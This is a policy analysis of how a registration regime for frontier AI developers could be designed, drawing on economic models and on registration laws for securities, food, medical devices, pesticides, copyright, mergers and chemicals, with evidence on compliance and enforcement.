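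*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that scales up a technology in steps it cannot reverse. The company learns about the dangers both by scaling and by waiting, and it knows at least as much as the officials. The policy with the best worst-case result is a limit on scaling that officials adjust as evidence comes in, with no charge for staying below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also supports a hard limit, combined with a fixed tax. These results favour hard limits over graduated charges when officials know little. Officials could not operate an adjustable limit without knowing how far each company had scaled. Registration is one way to find out, though it does not itself set a limit.

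*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a licensing scheme in which a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence under which its permitted price depends on test evidence. The scheme is meant to make non-compliant providers expect to earn less than the fee, so that they stay out, while compliant providers expect a profit. This is possible only if every mixture of non-compliant systems is itself non-compliant, and a checklist can easily fail that condition. Suppose a system may err at most 10% of the time on each of two tests. One system errs 16% of the time on the first test and 2% on the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends half its requests to each will err 9% of the time on both tests and pass, without having improved either system. A bare register sets no standard to game, but the problem would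 arise as soon as officials made registration depend on a checklist of test results.

The effect of a safety rule can also depend on which company it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety minimum that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than having no minimum. This result does not apply directly to a bank's duty to look up a model on a register, because that duty is not a safety minimum. It is still a reason not to place safety duties on customers alone.

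### Whether officials would close the service

The earlier example assumed that officials would carry out the closure. They may hesitate when millions of people and businesses use the service, and the developer will know this. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator still has reason to follow it whenever the time comes to apply it. A 30-day closure for a missing form seems to do poorly by that test, because once the developer has filed, keeping the service shut hurts its users and achieves little beyond deterring other developers.

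A threat to shut down a developer may not be credible. In aviation, according to Henry and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration rarely uses its power to ground aircraft. Trout argues that governments also cannot credibly promise not to rescue a critical industry after a disaster. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful, and probably less reason to believe it would be closed for long.

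The deterrence condition can include the probability that officials carry out the threat. In the example, a 30-day closure had an expected cost of $90 million if officials were certain to impose it, against $2 million for filing. The developer will therefore file as long as it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that officials would close the service. If the law instead required an approval that delayed the release by a week, at a cost of $70 million, the same threat would work only if the developer put the chance at nearly 80%. A doubtful threat is therefore enough to make a large developer file, but may not be enough to make it wait for approval. Smaller penalties, such as a ban on signing new customers, would hurt the developer less but be easier to believe.

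### What developers will look for and write down

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, models how sanctions affect a company's incentive to look for harms in a new product. The company can use some of its resources to look, which lowers its chance of finishing the product. Anything it finds becomes public. Officials can act only after release. They may investigate, fine the company if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof, although courts or politicians may block the ban.

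Suppose a product will earn $100 million, the fine for a proven harm is $40 million, and officials have a 25% chance of finding the harm themselves. A company that looks for the harm and finds it keeps $60 million. A company that never looks keeps $90 million on average (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 100), so it does better by not looking. If officials also try to ban any product whose harm is still unknown after they investigate, and succeed 80% of the time, not looking yields only $30 million on average, which gives the company a reason to look. If they would succeed less than 40% of the time, the company again earns more by not looking, even before counting the cost of the search. Companies therefore have less reason to look for harms when they doubt that officials can stop the product.

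Figueroa and colleagues also prove that if fines, ban powers and investigation budgets are set so that officials make the best decisions, the company has no reason to look for harm. Giving companies a reason to look means accepting some worse decisions by officials, for instance by allowing bans without proof even when the expected harm is small.

A register whose filings can serve as evidence creates a similar problem. If a developer reports that its tests revealed a dangerous ability, people who are later harmed can use the filing to prove that it knew. Suppose the report would add $500 million to the damages in a lawsuit that has a 2% chance of happening. Reporting then costs the developer $10 million on average. If officials have a 10% chance of discovering an omission, the penalty for it must exceed $100 million before the developer prefers to report the finding. The penalty for an incomplete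 filing therefore has to reflect the damages that a complete one might add, rather than the effort of preparing it.

Drug law can excuse a company's ignorance of side effects or punish it for concealing them. Henry and colleagues report that a British manufacturer can avoid litigation by arguing that it was unaware of a side effect and that science at the time could not have revealed it. This defence gives companies less reason to look for side effects. In the United States, large damages followed in cases such as that of the painkiller Vioxx, where evidence of side effects had not reached regulators or doctors. Such penalties encourage companies to report what they already know, but a company can still protect itself by not running the test. Hadfield's proposal that developers list the tests they ran would at least show which tests they had not run.

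Rewards can also encourage developers to file. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests rewarding developers that join a private oversight scheme with immunity from certain lawsuits over users' misuse of their models, or with a presumption in their favour that a claimant could rebut. A similar reward would probably fill a voluntary register quickly. If any filing earned the reward, however vague, developers would have little reason to mention a danger. Limiting the presumption to risks that the developer disclosed would give it a reason to disclose them.

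A legislature could instead bar claimants from using the filing as proof of fault, while still letting them demand the underlying test records. Developers could then write more openly in their filings. But claimants would lose some of the help a register gives them in bringing a case, and that help is one of the better reasons to have a register.

### Applying this to a few very large developers

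Most of these models contain one company and one regulator, while frontier AI has a handful of companies competing for the same customers. A month's closure would send some customers to rivals permanently, so the company could lose much more than a month's profit. Figueroa and colleagues model competition as a race that one company wins. In their model, each company spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would, although together they may spend more.

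Their main results also depend on a condition about how the chance of success rises with investment. They warn that the condition may not hold for technologies whose abilities appear suddenly with scale, and the model could then have several possible outcomes instead of one. Some researchers believe frontier AI is such a technology.

Henry and colleagues assume that the regulator acts only in society's interest, but acknowledge that industries can capture specialised agencies. An office that deals with five companies and recruits its experts from them seems especially exposed to capture. The models also assume that companies weigh costs sensibly. Trout imagines a founder who is convinced they have made superhuman AI safe, dismisses outside warnings and does not mind losing money. Fining such a founder or closing the service would do little to deter them.

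Detection probabilities are also hard to estimate. A tax office can estimate its detection rate from thousands of audits, but an AI authority would have only a few developers and a few years of filings, so the 30% in the examples could be badly wrong without anyone being able to tell. The cost of filing is just as uncertain. If it is mostly paperwork, almost any sanction will persuade a company with billions in revenue to register, and whether registration is a precondition or a reporting duty will have little effect on who files. But if filing means revealing how a model was made, it could cost many times more, and the size of the sanction would matter a great deal.

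## How registration laws outside AI are written

Legislatures settled many of these questions long ago for shares, food, medical devices, pesticides and books. Hadfield cites the rules for securities, devices and pesticides as precedents for a register of frontier models. All these laws use the term "registration", but their requirements are very different. A company selling shares must file and wait 20 days, a food plant gets a number once its form is complete, and a pesticide maker must persuade officials that its product will do no unreasonable harm.

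### Securities

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement about its business and finances with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main rule, section 5 of the Securities Act, appears in the U.S. Code as *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails* and makes it unlawful to sell a security "unless a registration statement is in effect". The company may not offer the shares until it files the statement, or sell them until the statement takes effect.

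Under the U.S. Code, a securities registration statement takes effect on the 20th day after filing, and an amendment normally restarts the count. Most companies add a standard clause that postpones the effective date until SEC staff have finished their comments, so a rule written as notice and wait works more like a review in practice. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, when few staff were available to comment, several companies left the clause out and sold their shares after 20 days.

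The SEC can refuse to let a registration statement take effect if it is incomplete or inaccurate on its face. If the SEC later finds that the statement contains something untrue, it can issue a stop order, which lasts until the company corrects the filing. It may demand the company's books to decide whether to issue a stop order, and can also issue one if the company refuses to cooperate. The US Congress's *Securities Act of 1933* provides that an effective statement is not SEC approval or a finding that the filing is true or the investment sound, and it forbids anyone to tell a buyer otherwise.

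A court can order an unregistered sale to stop and fine the company up to $50,000 or its whole gain, whichever is greater, with higher limits for fraud. Inflation adjustments have since raised the dollar figures. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison. Section 12(a)(1), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*, lets anyone who bought an unregistered security return it and recover the price with interest, minus any income received.

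Securities law makes it much easier to sue over a missing registration than over a false statement. Suppose an investor paid $20 for an unregistered share, received a dividend of 50 cents and watched the price fall to $5. The investor can return the share for $19.50 plus interest, without having to show that the company was careless or that the missing registration caused the fall. If the price had risen to $30, the investor would have kept the share. The investor has a year after the violation to sue, and a contract cannot waive this right. If the seller instead misled the buyer, it can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care, and it need not repay any loss that had another cause.

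A refund right would deter a developer from waiting to register until officials notice. If the developer had sold $10 million of subscriptions a day for a year by then, it could owe $3.65 billion in refunds, a thousand times the daily fine in the earlier example. Registering late would not reduce the refunds, because the earlier sales would still have been unlawful.

The comparison with shares is also weak in other ways. A customer can't return a year of answers, so a refund would give them that year's use for free. People who used the model without paying would recover nothing, nor would outsiders it harmed, although much of the worry about frontier AI concerns outsiders. Securities law also relies on investors and analysts reading public filings, whereas Hadfield's register would be confidential. And the SEC can recognise accounting principles written by a private standards body, which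 makes companies' accounts roughly comparable, but nobody has yet written equally settled principles for reporting AI safety tests.

### Food facilities

The rule for food facilities is the closest existing model for a register that sets no test for entry but allows registrations to be suspended. Under the U.S. Code, any facility that makes, processes, packs or holds food for consumption in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must give its names, addresses, contacts and, where the FDA asks, the kinds of food it handles. The FDA must then assign it a registration number. Facilities renew every two years, and those whose details have not changed can use a shorter form.

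The FDA can suspend a registration if food from the facility has "a reasonable probability of causing serious adverse health consequences or death". While the suspension lasts, "no person" may bring the facility's food into American commerce, so the ban binds distributors as well as the owner. The owner can have a hearing within two business days. If the suspension stands, the owner submits a plan to correct the problem. The FDA then has 14 days to review the plan. Only the head of the FDA may sign or lift a suspension. Failing to register and shipping food from a suspended facility are both crimes, and a first conviction can bring up to a year in prison.

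The FDA first used its power to suspend a food facility's registration in November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico. Sunland's products had made more than 40 people in 20 states ill with salmonella. Company records showed that over three years it had shipped, or cleared for shipping, parts of 11 lots of nut butter after its own tests had found the bacteria. Sunland had recalled its products two months before the suspension and was preparing to restart work. In December it accepted a court order setting conditions for reopening, and the FDA restored its registration. The suspension therefore kept an already closed plant from reopening until the court order was in place. The evidence of contamination came from inspections and company records, since the registration form held no information about salmonella.

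Congress created the FDA register in 2002 and added the power to suspend registrations in 2011. The law that FDA cites for that change also made registrants promise to admit inspectors. These additions give some support to the fear that registers grow. But the register has not become a licence in nearly 25 years. Congress kept a 2002 clause that forbids reading the section as authority for "an application, review, or licensing process", and added an exception only for suspended facilities that want their registration back.

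A standard of "reasonable probability" works for food because laboratories can find salmonella in a jar, match it to the strain in patients and trace it to a plant. Officials have no such test for whether a model will help someone build a weapon. They can also stop food from leaving a building, but a developer may already have published a model's parameters. The law exempts the list of food facilities from public disclosure, so a supermarket has to ask its supplier whether it is registered. A register like this would not support the buyer checks that Hadfield and McKernon and colleagues want.

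### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices register each establishment with the FDA every year and list the devices they make there. Under 21 CFR 807.39, an FDA regulation, registration "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products". Any suggestion of official approval based on registration is misleading and makes the device "misbranded". The government can seize misbranded devices, ask a court to stop their sale and prosecute the seller.

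This is stronger than a disclaimer in small print, because a company that boasts about registration puts its product at risk. But it has not ended the confusion, and in 2021 the FDA wrote to companies that were issuing registration certificates made to look like government documents. So a ban on claiming endorsement may not be enough to stop customers from reading the logo that McKernon and colleagues suggest for registered models as an endorsement.

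Device law also penalizes products made without registration, by treating a device as misbranded if it comes from "an establishment not duly registered". Read literally, this means that stock produced in February stays misbranded even if the maker registers in March. An AI law could likewise make it unlawful to sell a model trained by an unregistered developer, even if the developer registered later. A ban on unregistered training alone stops having any effect when the run ends, and this rule would solve that problem. It would also be very harsh on a developer that missed a deadline, because training a second model costs more than making a second batch of thermometers.

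The difference between registration and approval is easier to understand in medicine, where both exist. The FDA reviews riskier devices before sale through separate procedures, while many simple ones need only registration and listing. A buyer who knows this can ask whether a device was reviewed or only registered. If a country had a model register but no approval scheme, registration would be the highest official status a model could have, and customers would be more likely to mistake it for approval, even if the regulation said it was not.

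### Pesticides

US pesticide law makes registration both a condition of lawful sale and evidence of compliance. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* prohibits distributing or selling an unregistered pesticide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers a pesticide only after deciding, among other things, that it will work without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which makes registration a licence on the scale used earlier. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* extends the ban to pesticides whose registration the EPA has suspended or cancelled. *Pesticide Litigation* puts the civil penalty at up to $5,000 per offence, which inflation adjustments have since raised.

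Registration is never "a defense for the commission of any offense" under the law. It is, however, "prima facie evidence" that the product, label and packaging comply with the registration provisions, as long as no cancellation proceedings are under way. Prima facie evidence is enough to prove a point unless someone produces evidence against it. The rule that registration is no defence goes back at least to the US Congress's *Public Law 92-516* (1972).

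The two sentences don't conflict, because they apply to different charges. If the EPA accuses a company of selling a product with a defective label, the company can point to its registration, and the EPA then has to show what is wrong. If the company sells a batch whose ingredients differ from the formula it filed, that is a separate offence, and registration is no defence. An AI law could copy this arrangement almost word for word. Registration would be initial proof that the filing met the requirements for filings, but no defence to a charge that the developer had released a different model from the one it described. A chemist can compare a pesticide with its formula, but developers retrain, adjust and re-route their models all the time, so the hard part would be deciding what counts as a different model.

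The pesticide law also covers evidence that arrives late or is expensive to produce. The EPA can register a new active ingredient for a limited time while the maker finishes its tests, if use in the meantime poses no unreasonable risk and serves the public interest. It can later demand more data and suspend the registration if the company takes no steps to supply them. For ten years, rivals generally need a company's permission to rely on data that supported the first registration of a new ingredient, and for some time after that they must offer to pay. The company therefore gets something of value from testing, and a similar rule might make AI developers less reluctant to look for harms.

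Temporary registration seems attractive for AI because its safety tests are immature, but officials would still have to judge that a few months or years of use will be safe enough. AI would also need more frequent reviews than pesticides, each of which the EPA reviews every 15 years, longer than large language models have existed.

### What a presumption did in court

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a pesticide's federal registration can block an injured person's claim that its label should have carried a warning. A Missouri court had awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, because the label carried no cancer warning. The justices threw out the award by seven votes to two, News From The States reported. The EPA had registered Roundup and approved its label without such a warning, and federal law forbids states to impose labelling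 requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* quotes the central step in the Court's reasoning, that the EPA's decision to register the product with that label "constitutes a federal labeling requirement".

The dissent relied on the evidence clause. It argued, in Bergeson & Campbell's summary, that registration is only prima facie evidence of compliance, so a jury could still find that the label broke the law. The dissent's reading of that clause is the plainer one if the clause is taken alone. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) reports that the majority held the clause did not change the effect of the separate ban on additional state requirements. People with new evidence of danger can petition the EPA to change or cancel the registration, according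 to a passage of the opinion quoted in Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026), but a petition pays them no damages.

A modest presumption in one section of a law can therefore become near-immunity when another section overrides state law. Dechert (2026) expects the reasoning to reach other products with similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. An AI developer that had only filed a registration would have a weaker argument than Monsanto, because an office that only stores filings has not decided what warnings a model needs. The argument would be stronger if officials reviewed the filing, or read it and let a waiting period run out. A legislature that wants both registration and lawsuits has to say in the statute that registering does not block claims for harm.

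### Copyright

US copyright law gives registration important legal effects without making it a condition of owning or publishing a work. An author owns the copyright in a book as soon as they write it. But under section 411(a) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of an American work generally cannot sue a copier until registration "has been made". Under section 410(c), a certificate obtained before or within five years of publication is prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid and the facts stated in it are true. If the owner registers later, the court decides how much weight to give the certificate.

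In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), a news organisation sued a website that had kept the organisation's articles online after cancelling their licence agreement. The news organisation had applied to register the articles, but the Copyright Office had not yet acted. US copyright law generally bars an infringement suit until registration "has been made", and the Supreme Court held unanimously that this happens when the Office registers the work, so applying is not enough. Owners' access to court therefore depended on how fast the Office worked. Registration then took about seven months, compared with a week or two in 1956. The Court acknowledged the delay and left it to Congress to fix.

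A copyright owner can register after discovering infringement and still sue over what happened before registration. However, an owner who waited usually loses the right to legal fees and to fixed damages, which can reach $30,000 a work even if the owner cannot prove a loss. An owner who registers within three months of publication keeps both rights. If the Copyright Office refuses to register the work, the owner can still sue after notifying the Office.

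AI developers have less to gain from an equivalent rule, because copyright owners register in order to use the courts and frontier developers mostly want to stay out of them. A legislature could give developers a similar motive by barring unregistered ones from enforcing their customer contracts or suing rivals for copying their models. The service would keep running for the hospitals and banks that use it, but the penalty would deter only developers that expect to need a court from skipping registration. The presumption is also riskier for AI, because a false safety filing could protect a dangerous model, while a false copyright certificate that misleads a court may make one defendant pay damages it does not owe.

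### The choices a drafter has to make

| Law | What is unlawful or barred without registration | What registration proves | Can officials refuse or suspend it? | Can private parties enforce it? | Does late registration cure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | Selling the security | Nothing about truth or merit | Yes, for an incomplete or untrue filing | Buyers can recover the price | For later sales only |
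| Food facilities | Operating without registering; distribution after a suspension | Nothing about safety | No review at filing; suspension for danger | No | From then on |
| Medical devices | Selling devices from an unregistered establishment | Expressly not approval | Officials act against the device instead | No | Apparently not for devices already made |
| Pesticides | Selling the product | Compliance with the registration provisions, unless rebutted | Yes, both | No, but they can petition the EPA | For later sales only |
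| Copyright | Suing a copier | Validity of the right, if early | Refusal, but the owner may still sue | Only the owner sues | Mostly, with weaker remedies |

Apart from copyright, these laws mainly control products on their way to market, so none is a good guide to regulating a model that a company uses only internally. The Federal Select Agent Program, the US register of dangerous germs and toxins, is a better guide because it covers laboratories that merely hold them. According to McKernon and colleagues, the laboratories report which substances they will handle and who has access, and officials verify this with inspections and background checks. An AI law modelled on the program would regulate possessing or operating a model.

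If legislators want registration to take effect on submission, the statute has to specify that. If it requires only that a developer "be registered", a court might follow *Fourth Estate* and hold that the developer is not registered until an official acts on the submission. A backlog would then delay releases even though the legislature had not voted to require a licence.

If registration is to serve as evidence, the law should state who may use it against whom. The pesticide presumption matters mainly in disputes over the registration rules, while a copyright owner can use a certificate against a copier who had no part in the filing. Securities filings are mostly used against the filer, since the U.S. Code lets buyers claim damages when a registration statement was false. An AI statute could presume, in disputes between a developer and the authority, that the developer filed properly, but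 give the developer no presumption against an injured person. The presumption could lapse as soon as the authority opened proceedings, as the pesticide presumption does.

The laws allow suspension for danger (food), falsehood (securities) or failure to supply data (pesticides). For AI, falsehood and failure to supply data would be much easier to prove than danger. They would cover a developer that lied about its tests or refused to explain a worrying result, but not one that honestly reported a dangerous model. A food suspension can take effect at once, with a hearing afterwards, whereas the SEC has to give notice and a chance of a hearing before it issues a stop order. A pesticide maker that ignores a demand for data has 30 days to comply or ask for a hearing, and the EPA must then decide within 75 days. An AI law could let one senior official order immediate suspension for danger, and use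 slower procedures for defects in the paperwork.

Private enforcement matters most where the authority is small or reluctant to act. Refunds would encourage customers to find unregistered models, but also encourage lawyers to look for training runs just over the threshold, where the compute figure is uncertain. Limiting the refund owed by developers that had made a reasonable estimate of their compute would solve most of this problem.

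Federal securities law offers a limited model for forgiving lateness. For three years after a 1996 reform, a state could require an issuer to register its securities if the issuer refused to pay the state's fees, but a delay that the issuer "promptly remedied" did not count as a refusal. Copyright law offers a more gradual model, in which the benefits of registration shrink the later it comes. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that filed before training could have the full presumption, one that filed before release a narrower one, and one that filed after release none.

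## What happened when filing rules in other industries changed

How companies and officials will respond to a registration law is hard to predict from its wording. Some measurements of their responses exist for mergers, industrial chemicals and private share sales, but the quality varies. The merger research compares deals affected by a change in the law with deals that were not. The other figures mostly count late reviews, faulty filings or missing forms, with no matching count from before the rule changed.

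### Why companies report mergers in advance

Before 1976, American companies that expected an antitrust challenge often merged and combined their operations before officials found out. Undoing such a merger could take years. The government's case against El Paso Natural Gas, which had bought its only potential rival in one market, lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore made companies report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, and wait before completing them.

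Under the U.S. Code, companies that file to merge must normally wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, they can extend the wait until 30 days after the documents arrive, and only a court can extend it further. Officials can also end the wait early. If they do nothing, the companies may merge, but officials can still challenge the merger later. An AI law could likewise let an authority act later if invented test results had led it to let the waiting period run out.

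Companies that merge without filing, or before the waiting period ends, owe a fine for each day they are in violation. Congress set the maximum at $10,000 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $53,088 (Holland & Knight, 2026). A frontier developer earning $10 million a day would make that much in under eight minutes. Courts can also order the companies to comply and extend the waiting period until they do, which probably worries a large company more than the fine does.

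Penalties have been small for the companies involved. In January 2025, three oil producers paid $5.6 million, a record for taking control too early (Gibson Dunn, 2025). The FTC alleged that they had coordinated business decisions and shared sensitive information during 94 days when they should have stayed separate (Demetriou, *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty*). In 2026, the FTC obtained $12 million from Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, the largest penalty yet for failing to file. The previous high was $11 million, in 2016 (Weil, *Mind the Threshold*).

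The Edwards case shows how companies can try to stay below a reporting threshold. Edwards agreed to pay Genesis $115 million, plus later payments, for a maker of heart valves, and at the same time agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. Companies then had to report deals of $119.5 million or more. The FTC argued that the two payments belonged to one deal, and the companies settled without admitting this. A day after completing the purchase, Edwards tried to buy the valve maker's only competitor, and the FTC had to go to court to stop it. A developer could similarly divide a large training run into two smaller ones on paper, so a compute threshold needs a rule on which runs to add together.

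### What happened when Congress exempted smaller mergers

In 2001 Congress raised the reporting threshold for mergers from roughly $10 million to $50 million without changing which mergers were illegal, and notifications fell by 70%. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to study what happens when antitrust officials stop hearing about smaller deals. It divided about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 into those that Congress had newly exempted and larger ones that companies had to report throughout. It then separated mergers between competitors from the others in each group, because antitrust officials are most likely to challenge a company that buys a competitor.

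Suppose that after the change, small mergers between competitors rise by 50% and other small mergers by 10%, while large mergers between competitors rise by 12% and other large mergers by 10%. The gap between the two growth rates is 40 percentage points for small deals and 2 points for large ones. The estimated effect of the exemption is the difference between those gaps, 38 points. A general merger boom would not produce this difference, because it would also affect the comparison groups.

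Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the increase at 324 such mergers a year, and the companies bought in this way over ten years had a combined revenue of about $50 billion. Leaving out every deal above $150 million, or every software deal, hardly changed the estimate. Officials had blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change, so they would not have blocked most of the extra ones. Companies had not been proposing these mergers, presumably because they would have had to report them.

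In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts that the exemption led to more mergers but doubts that they did harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code. Such codes cover far more than one market, so two funeral homes in distant states would count as competitors. Stapp cites a comparison with old cartel cases in which 16 of 19 industry codes, chosen because they seemed to match real markets, were at least ten times too broad. Some companies may also have avoided harmless mergers for fear that officials would challenge them by mistake. Wollmann agrees that the 2019 results do not show which threshold would be best.

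Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism by examining dialysis clinics, which have clear local markets. Patients need dialysis several times a week, so they use clinics near home. Medicare sets most of the prices, which leaves clinics to compete on quality. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, around half of which companies had to report. When a reported purchase would have left a local market with very little competition, the FTC made the buyer sell clinics nearly 90% of the time. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even if the buyer gained a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64%.

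Wollmann estimates that making companies report all of these purchases would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. The estimate relies on a model of how the companies would have behaved and omits their filing costs, but those costs would have to exceed about $2 billion to outweigh the estimated benefits.

Later work on all industries also supports the main result, though less precisely. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries that the 2001 change affected more with those it affected less. It links the change to a shift towards deals within the same industry and towards repeat acquirers, with large differences between manufacturing and services. It also finds a shift towards larger deals, which would be unexpected if the exemption had simply led to more small mergers.

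Companies also became more secretive. Most merging companies never publish the price, and the 2019 study had to leave those deals out. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that by 2011 deals with unpublished prices had increased by nearly 50% relative to the rest. Among them, too, mergers between competitors became more common relative to other mergers after 2001. One likely reason is that announcing the price of an exempt merger may alert officials, who would already know about a merger that had to be reported. AI developers below a threshold would have a similar reason not to publish how much compute they use, which could make it harder for researchers to tell whether the threshold was set at the right level.

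The merger evidence concerns a filing rule that supports another law. The FTC could act on a notification because the Clayton Act already prohibited mergers that reduced competition. If a country has no law against releasing a dangerous model, officials who receive a filing describing one have little to enforce. The merger studies also cannot separate the effect of filing from the effect of the waiting period, because exempt companies avoided both. They are strong evidence that officials need to be told about an activity in time to act, but they do not show whether an early reporting deadline without a waiting period would have worked just as well.

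### Replacing permission by silence with a required decision

In 2016, Congress moved US chemicals law from notice and wait to licensing. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wanted to make a new chemical notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could start after 90 days unless the agency acted. The 90-day limit remains, but the company must now wait for the EPA's formal decision about the chemical's risk to health and the environment, even if the limit has passed.

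In a 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how long the EPA's decisions took. Its main finding, as summarised by Bergeson & Campbell, was that of the reviews the EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10% within 90 days. The figure excludes unfinished reviews. In a January 2025 follow-up, the GAO concluded that the EPA would be better able to speed up its reviews if it tracked its performance systematically.

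The EPA reviews a fairly small number of applications. It says it has received about 500 notices and similar applications a year, which it must review within 90 days. But when a company sends new information during a review, staff may have to redo some or all of the risk assessment. The *American Chemistry Council's New Chemicals Analysis*, an undated count by the industry's main lobby group, lists 446 new chemicals under review, of which 409 had passed the 90-day mark. If the EPA received and completed 500 cases a year, a queue of 446 would mean that the average review took about 11 months. The law lets the EPA extend a review to 180 days, so some of the 409 were probably still within the legal limit.

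The loss of permission by silence did not cause all of these delays. The same amendment also gave the EPA more work, since staff now had to reach a finding on every chemical and could no longer let the review period expire for those that seemed harmless. The GAO's figures also include no comparison with similar reviews under the old rule. The share of reviews finished on time measures only delay, so it cannot show whether a slow review kept a dangerous chemical off the market, which might have justified the wait.

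The chemicals case shows that a deadline does little for applicants if officials can miss it without consequence. A legislature that wants officials to decide on every model could let a developer ask a court to order a decision after a missed deadline, or could refund part of the developer's fee. Letting the developer go ahead once the deadline passes would turn the licence back into a notice-and-wait rule.

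### No data, no market

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, shows what companies file when they can sell a product without first persuading officials that it is safe. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). According to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), companies may sell a chemical in the EU only if they have registered it and supplied the information needed for its safe use, a rule usually summarised as "no data, no market". For most chemicals, registration is close to a precondition that filing alone satisfies, because the company does not need officials to decide whether the chemical is safe.

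Many of the chemical registrations lacked required data. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) examined registration dossiers from 2010, the year of the first deadline. According to a presentation by ECHA (2015), the researchers checked 1,932 dossiers by hand in five months against seven requirements, such as tests for reproductive harm and for whether the chemical breaks down in the environment. The German Environment Agency, which funded the work, reported results for 1,814 dossiers. Of these, 58% failed at least one requirement and 27% failed two or more.

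The 58% failure rate sounds worse than it is, because a dossier can fail any of seven requirements. If every dossier had a 12% chance of failing each requirement, independently of the others, 59% would fail at least one (1 − 0.88^7), but only about 20% would fail two or more. The actual figure of 27% suggests that failures were concentrated in some dossiers, as one would expect if some companies took much less care than others.

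The second part of *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) reports results by requirement instead of by whole dossier. According to the Food Packaging Forum's summary, the data for a given requirement were compliant in 45% of cases on average and non-compliant in 24%. The researchers could not reach a conclusion in the other 31%. REACH lets companies leave out a test or use other evidence if they can justify it, and a quick check may not be enough to judge the justification. The true share of deficient data could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 55%, and the two studies cannot show whether filings improved.

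ECHA's own checks found more problems. According to BfR's *Mind the Gap*, ECHA's director of evaluation told a workshop that by the end of 2013 the agency had checked over 1,000 dossiers from the first deadline and found 69% of them deficient. This was partly because ECHA did not choose most of those dossiers at random. In 2018, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*, ECHA completed 286 evaluations and asked for more information in 211 of them (74%). It then planned to check about 30% of all registered substances by 2027, instead of the 5% of dossiers that the law required.

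A company with a deficient dossier usually keeps its access to the market while it corrects the problem. ECHA said in a 2018 statement, which appears in CIRS Group's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved*, that a large majority of companies supply the missing information once it formally orders them to. Counts of revoked registrations are much harder to find than counts of faulty dossiers. Revocation for poor data was evidently not routine, because the European Commission was still promising in its 2020 chemicals strategy to introduce it.

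This gives companies a reason to file first and test later. Suppose a missing study costs €500,000, a company has a 5% chance of being checked, and the only consequence of failing is an order to do the study. By leaving the study out, the company expects to spend €25,000 instead of €500,000. It has to file something to enter the market, but it has little reason to file better data because it does not expect to lose its registration. Buyers see only that the chemical is registered.

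### When the form stopped being a condition

Companies that sell shares privately, for example to venture capital funds, can avoid full securities registration under an exemption called Regulation D. Within 15 days of the first sale, they must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a short notice, Form D, which names the company's directors and officers and states how much it has raised. Until 1989, a company that did not file lost the exemption, so its sale became an unregistered one and the buyers could ask for their money back.

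In 1989, the SEC kept filing Form D as a reporting duty but stopped making it a condition of the Regulation D exemption, according to its *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (2008). As a new incentive to file, it barred companies from using Regulation D in future if a court had issued an injunction against them for not filing.

In *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, Hanley and Yu looked for regulatory filings for more than 44,000 rounds of venture capital funding between 2009 and 2019 and found none for about 58% of them. Companies filed more often when a round was large, had many investors or followed press coverage, all of which make a round harder to hide. Early-stage companies, which often have more to keep from competitors, filed less often.

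Some companies that didn't file Form D were probably acting lawfully, because they could use other exemptions that don't require it. Those exemptions generally require a notice to state officials, so Hanley and Yu checked California's records. Where a California company had sold to a California fund without filing Form D, over 54% of the rounds had no state notice either. This suggests widespread non-compliance but does not prove it. They matched forms to rounds by company name, place and date, and any match they missed would make non-compliance look more common than it was.

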